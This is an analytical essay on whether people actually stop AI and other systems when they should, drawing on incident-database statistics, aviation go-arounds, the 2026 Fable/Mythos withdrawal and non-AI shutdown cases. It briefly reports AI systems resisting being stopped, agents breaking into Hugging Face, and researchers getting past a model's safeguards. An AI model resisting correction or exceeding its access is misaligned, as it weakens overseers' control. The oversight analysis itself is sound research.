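The largest study is Perez's analysis of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms that wouldn't have happened without an AI system. A nonprofit runs the database, which is modelled on aviation incident registries. Perez developed coding rules using 80 of the 1,480 incidents in the database in May 2026, then applied the rules to the other 1,400.

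Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded every incident. They first coded whether AI was central to the harm, which removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. They then recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance, and personally decided those involving agentic systems or physical harm.

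In 972 of the incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came mostly from institutions:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

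The study counts an action as a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but the study counts this as no stop because the harm was already over. A measure of how often companies withdraw a system after it has hurt someone would be higher than 20%.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. People or machines stopped the system in another 241 incidents, so they used an available stop only about two times in five. In the other 632 incidents without a stop, one was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal or institutional authority to make it or nobody had built the necessary technology. Whether the authority or the technology was missing depended heavily on the kind of harm.

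| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The last row is the closest to plants and hospitals, though not very close. Of the 51 physical harms for which the technology was missing, 18 involved chatbots (mostly self-harm or bad medical advice), 15 involved vehicles and 9 involved robots.

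Systems with more autonomy were more likely to be stopped. The share stopped rose from 18% for systems with no autonomy to 23% for those that assist a human decision and 32% for agentic ones. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. One was a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the other was the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept returning to a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it.

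### How incidents get into the database

The main weakness of the 80% figure is that a harm has to become public before anyone can enter it in the database. Suppose 1,000 AI systems begin to do harm, and people stop half of them in time. If 80% of the unstopped cases are reported but only 20% of the stopped ones, the database will receive 400 unstopped cases and 100 stopped ones. It will then show no stop in 80% of incidents, although the true figure is 50%. The database does accept near harms, which reduces the problem, but Perez acknowledges that a stop that quietly prevents any harm is less likely to be reported.

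The coding is also uncertain. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed the coding of five. Distinguishing an unused stop from an absent one was among the hardest judgments, so the figure of two in five is rough.

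The split between missing authority and missing technology depends partly on how Perez classified cases involving deepfakes and similar content. Perez counted these as missing authority, reasoning that the law imposed no duty to remove the content and offered no remedy that worked across borders. Someone who gave more weight to the difficulty of detecting such content automatically would count many of these cases as missing technology.

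The larger problem in judging whether people make costly stops is that the coding rules didn't cover how costly a stop would have been. Many of the 340 unused stops may not have been costly. Taking down a chatbot that spreads false rumours, for example, usually hurts only its owner. The study shows that inaction is common among reported harms, but it can't show that people failed to act because stopping was costly.

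### Pilots who land anyway

Aviation has better figures because airlines can monitor ordinary landings as well as accidents. An approach is stable if the aircraft's speed, rate of descent and path are within set limits by the time it reaches a set height. If they aren't, airline policy normally requires a go-around, in which the pilots break off the landing, climb away and try again.

An unstable landing approach should end in a go-around. About 4% of approaches are unstable, and only around 3% of those end in a go-around, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017).

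This is striking because the conditions for stopping are so favourable. Pilots have the authority to stop and a written rule for when to use it, and they can try the same runway again. Stopping usually just uses some extra fuel and causes a delay. Pilots also share the danger if they are wrong, which the managers of an AI company usually don't.

Pilots who continue an approach that is outside its limits may be judging the risk correctly each time. An approach that was slightly too fast at the set height may be back within limits a few seconds later. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* calls failure to go around the number one risk factor in approach and landing accidents, but it also warns that going around has its own risks, which the industry should understand before encouraging pilots to do it more often.

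Experience does little to correct pilots who wrongly ignore the rule to abandon an unstable landing. If one unstable landing in 10,000 ends in an accident, a pilot who ignores the rule 1,000 times still has about a 90% chance of never having one, and might reasonably conclude that the rule is too strict. Operators of an AI controller could reach the same conclusion about their rule for stopping it after ignoring a series of warnings without an accident, especially if most of the warnings were false.

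### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government caused the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model that Anthropic had released on 9 June and that the public was already using. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

Two days later Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past some of the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the morning of 12 June, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down.

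A formal US government order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 or a second model, and this included Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The software developer Willison (2026) had a program sending Fable a short greeting about once a minute. The program got its last reply just before 9:58 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived, and an error message a minute later.

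The error message told users to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers had a fallback, but the change was abrupt. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated tasks frozen halfway through, and that companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

Security teams had more to lose, because some had been using Mythos to look for flaws in their own software before attackers found them. A former White House cyber official said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the halt left these teams less time to prepare. More than a hundred security and technology executives eventually signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. They argued, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*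 (2026), that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers.

These accounts of the disruption don't show how long the frozen work took to resume, or whether any company was hacked through a flaw that Mythos would have found. The harm was probably modest, because the public had used Fable for only three days and people still knew how to work without it. It could have been much greater a year later. In early testing, the payments company Stripe had used Fable to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken its engineers more than two months. A company that had come to plan around that speed would find an older model a much poorer substitute.

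### Whether the cost brought the models back

On 26 June the government let a limited group of American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable, which returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic said the first group consisted of "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

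This order is consistent with officials trying to limit the disruption, since these customers had the strongest case for needing the model. But the government also had the most reason to trust them, so officials concerned only with security might have chosen the same order.

Officials did face pressure over the disruption from the restrictions. Besides the executives' letter, a letter to the Commerce Department that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published on 18 June warned that critical infrastructure, healthcare and other sectors increasingly relied on such models. However, Wingrove and Metz report that officials privately told Anthropic the restrictions would end once the company had dealt with the security concerns.

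Anthropic did this by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests to the main one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests than before. In effect, the government and the company replaced a full stop with a partial one with a fallback. A partial stop would have been far less disruptive on 12 June, but nobody had one ready, and the full stop lasted more than two weeks.

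It is unclear whether the stop was justified. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access itself. The commentator thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no real bypass, but that Anthropic should still have taken the model down when the government asked.

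Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence about what a developer would do with a model it believed to be dangerous. Either its large commercial interest in keeping Fable available or its belief that the risk was very small would explain the decision. The case is better evidence about outside authority, because a government that bore little of the cost was able to get a model withdrawn within hours, on evidence that many experts considered poor.

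### Three other AI systems

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospitals paused all alerts from an AI tool after staff complained. The tool, made by the records company Epic, warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to Fierce Healthcare, a study of 24 hospitals found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the three weeks after each hospital's first COVID-19 case, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled.

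This stop caused little disruption because the tool only gave advice, and doctors and nurses were still examining their patients. It also turned out that they weren't losing much. When researchers checked the tool against records from 2018 and 2019, it had missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it had raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays (NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, summarises the results). Only about one in eight of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

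User protests can lead a company to reverse a stop, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Many people had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and some described its removal as losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and didn't reverse that decision despite further protests.

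OpenAI explained the second removal by saying only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This suggests the stop became possible because fewer people depended on the model, though the figure is low partly because free users hadn't been able to choose it since August. Both removals were also mainly product decisions. A company that gave in to complaints about a product might hold firm if it thought the product was dangerous, but by the second removal, lawsuits had already blamed GPT-4o for harm to vulnerable users.

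The US military's removal of Claude was much slower. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In late February 2026, after talks broke down, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and Wingrove and Metz reported in June that the Pentagon was seeking other suppliers.

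Six months is a long time for a department to keep using something it has called a threat to national security. The most likely explanation is that removing Claude immediately would have disrupted work that relied on it. However, the dispute was about the terms on which the military could use the model, not about a fault that might cause an accident at any moment. Anthropic also challenged the designation in court, which makes it harder to treat the case as a simple test of whether the government would carry out its decision.

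### A pipeline that stopped within about an hour

In 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, at great expense to itself. On the morning of 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on the company's office network. A control-room supervisor ordered a halt, and staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipe little more than an hour after the employee found the note.

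The attackers hadn't taken over the pipeline's controls. The company's chief executive later told Congress that it had shut the pipeline down to keep the malware from spreading to them. It stayed shut for five days, and many filling stations in the southeast ran out of fuel, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks.

Colonial ran part of its pipeline system by hand for a time, but trucks and other pipelines couldn't replace the rest. In 2022, the federal pipeline regulator proposed a fine of nearly $1 million, arguing that the company's failure to plan for a manual shutdown and restart had contributed to the disruption.

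Colonial's decision is evidence that people sometimes make a costly stop without a good fallback. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, because Colonial itself would have borne much of the harm if it had continued and lost control of a pipeline full of petrol. The supervisor could also act without asking the executives, who might have taken longer to agree.

### A bank with a plan for its own failure

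Banking regulators have spent more than a decade trying to convince investors that governments won't rescue a large failing bank. Before the 2008 financial crisis, governments could say they wouldn't, but investors expected a rescue anyway because a large bank's collapse could cut off payments and credit to millions of people. The same time inconsistency weakens promises to shut down AI systems.

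Regulators responded with the living will, or resolution plan, which sets out how the authorities could deal with a failing bank without a taxpayer rescue while keeping its essential services running. For the largest banks, the usual method is a bail-in, in which the authorities wipe out the shareholders and turn some of the bank's debt into new shares. Investors absorb the losses over a weekend, and the bank opens on Monday with enough capital to continue.

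Regulators also check the plans. In the United States, a large bank has to submit its plan to the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. If both agencies find that the plan isn't credible, they can impose stricter capital rules on the bank, limit its growth and eventually make it sell parts of its business. They rejected the plans of five large banks in 2016. No AI developer faces a comparable review of whether its customers could cope with a shutdown.

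Switzerland had such a plan for Credit Suisse, one of the 30 or so banks that regulators consider most important to the world's financial system. In March 2023 customers were withdrawing money so quickly that the bank was close to failing. The authorities had prepared a bail-in, but instead they arranged over one weekend for UBS, a rival bank, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs, with support from the government and the central bank. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said afterwards that carrying out the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis.

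The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, reviewed the case that October. It concluded that the international approach to failing banks was sound, and that the Swiss authorities had a workable alternative to the sale. It also found that authorities still needed larger public sources of emergency cash, a clearer legal route to converting debt held by foreign investors, and more ways to handle a failure.

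People who expect shutdown promises to fail can fairly cite this case. The authorities had legal powers, a detailed plan and years to prepare, yet they chose a different course when the time came to use the plan. One likely reason is that nobody had tried a bail-in on such an important bank, so the authorities couldn't be sure how it would affect other banks.

A defender of living wills can reply that the authorities had a better option in selling Credit Suisse to UBS. Credit Suisse still stopped being an independent bank, its shareholders lost most of their money, and the owners of about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds lost everything. The unused plan may also have strengthened the government's position in its talks with UBS. But such a sale needs a healthy rival that can take over every customer in a weekend, and a large AI developer's rivals might lack the spare capacity.

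### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who decided | Who bore most of the cost | Fallback | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts, 2020 | The hospital | Patients whose sepsis staff might notice later | Staff's own checks | Paused the alerts |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | A control-room supervisor | The company and its customers | Very limited | Stopped everything in about an hour |
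| Credit Suisse, 2023 | Swiss authorities | Investors, with some risk to taxpayers | An untested plan, and a willing buyer | Set the plan aside and arranged a sale |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | OpenAI | Attached users | A newer model | Reversed the removal within days |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | The president and the Pentagon | The military and Anthropic | Other suppliers, after a delay | Allowed six months |
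| Fable and Mythos, 2026 | The US government | Anthropic and its customers | Older and rival models | Had two models withdrawn within hours |

The two cases from 2026 are worth comparing because they involve the same government and developer. Officials demanded a stop within 90 minutes when most of the burden fell on Anthropic's customers, but allowed six months when it would have fallen on the military. That fits the expectation that people are quicker to order a stop when others bear the burden. But officials also considered the danger in June urgent, which could explain the difference by itself.

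Most of the AI stops were partial. Michigan turned off alerts and left the patients' records alone, and Anthropic withdrew two models while the rest kept running. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2025 but left it available to software developers. People seem more willing to stop something when they can keep most of what they rely on, although in these cases a partial stop was also enough to address the problem.

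Colonial shows that people sometimes make a very costly stop quickly and without a good fallback. Credit Suisse shows that a detailed plan and the legal power to use it don't guarantee that anyone will. The six cases can't show how often either happens, because they are well known for being dramatic. A manager who quietly leaves a risky system running doesn't make the news unless it later fails.

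The four AI cases also do not include the most important kind, in which someone has to switch off a system that people have depended on for years to control a physical process or keep patients alive.

### Counting the stops that people don't make

The go-around figure is informative because somebody counted the unstable approaches that ended in an ordinary landing. AI developers and deployers could keep a similar record of each time a stated condition for stopping was met, what the person in charge decided, and how long the decision took.

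Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face. When a monitor flags apparently dangerous activity by an agent, staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Stopping is therefore the default, and staff have to justify continuing. To show whether staff carry out these stops, OpenAI could publish how many alerts it received, how many led to a pause, and how many dismissed alerts turned out to be real.

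Learning much would take a fair number of alerts. If staff paused the agent in 15 of the 20 cases where they should have, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The results would also cover OpenAI's own agents, which are much less disruptive to pause than a model that hospitals depend on.

For the costlier cases, rehearsals would show whether a stop is workable, but not whether the person in charge would order a real one, because everyone would know the rehearsals were exercises. An independent examiner could test that by giving the person in charge realistic evidence of a serious fault, without revealing that it was simulated, and intercepting any stop order before it reached the system. Everyone involved would have to agree to such tests in advance, without knowing when they would come, and the examiner would have to be able to call one off at once if a real emergency began.

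The examiner could run the same test at deployers with low interruption costs and at others with high ones, setting the simulated risk well above the stop threshold each time. If 90% of the first group ordered the stop but only 40% of the second did, fewer than 20 tests in each group would probably detect the difference. Such a difference would be strong evidence that dependence makes people avoid stops even when stopping is right. If both groups ordered the stop about equally often, deployers could worry less about whether the people in charge would order one and spend more of their money on the fallback.
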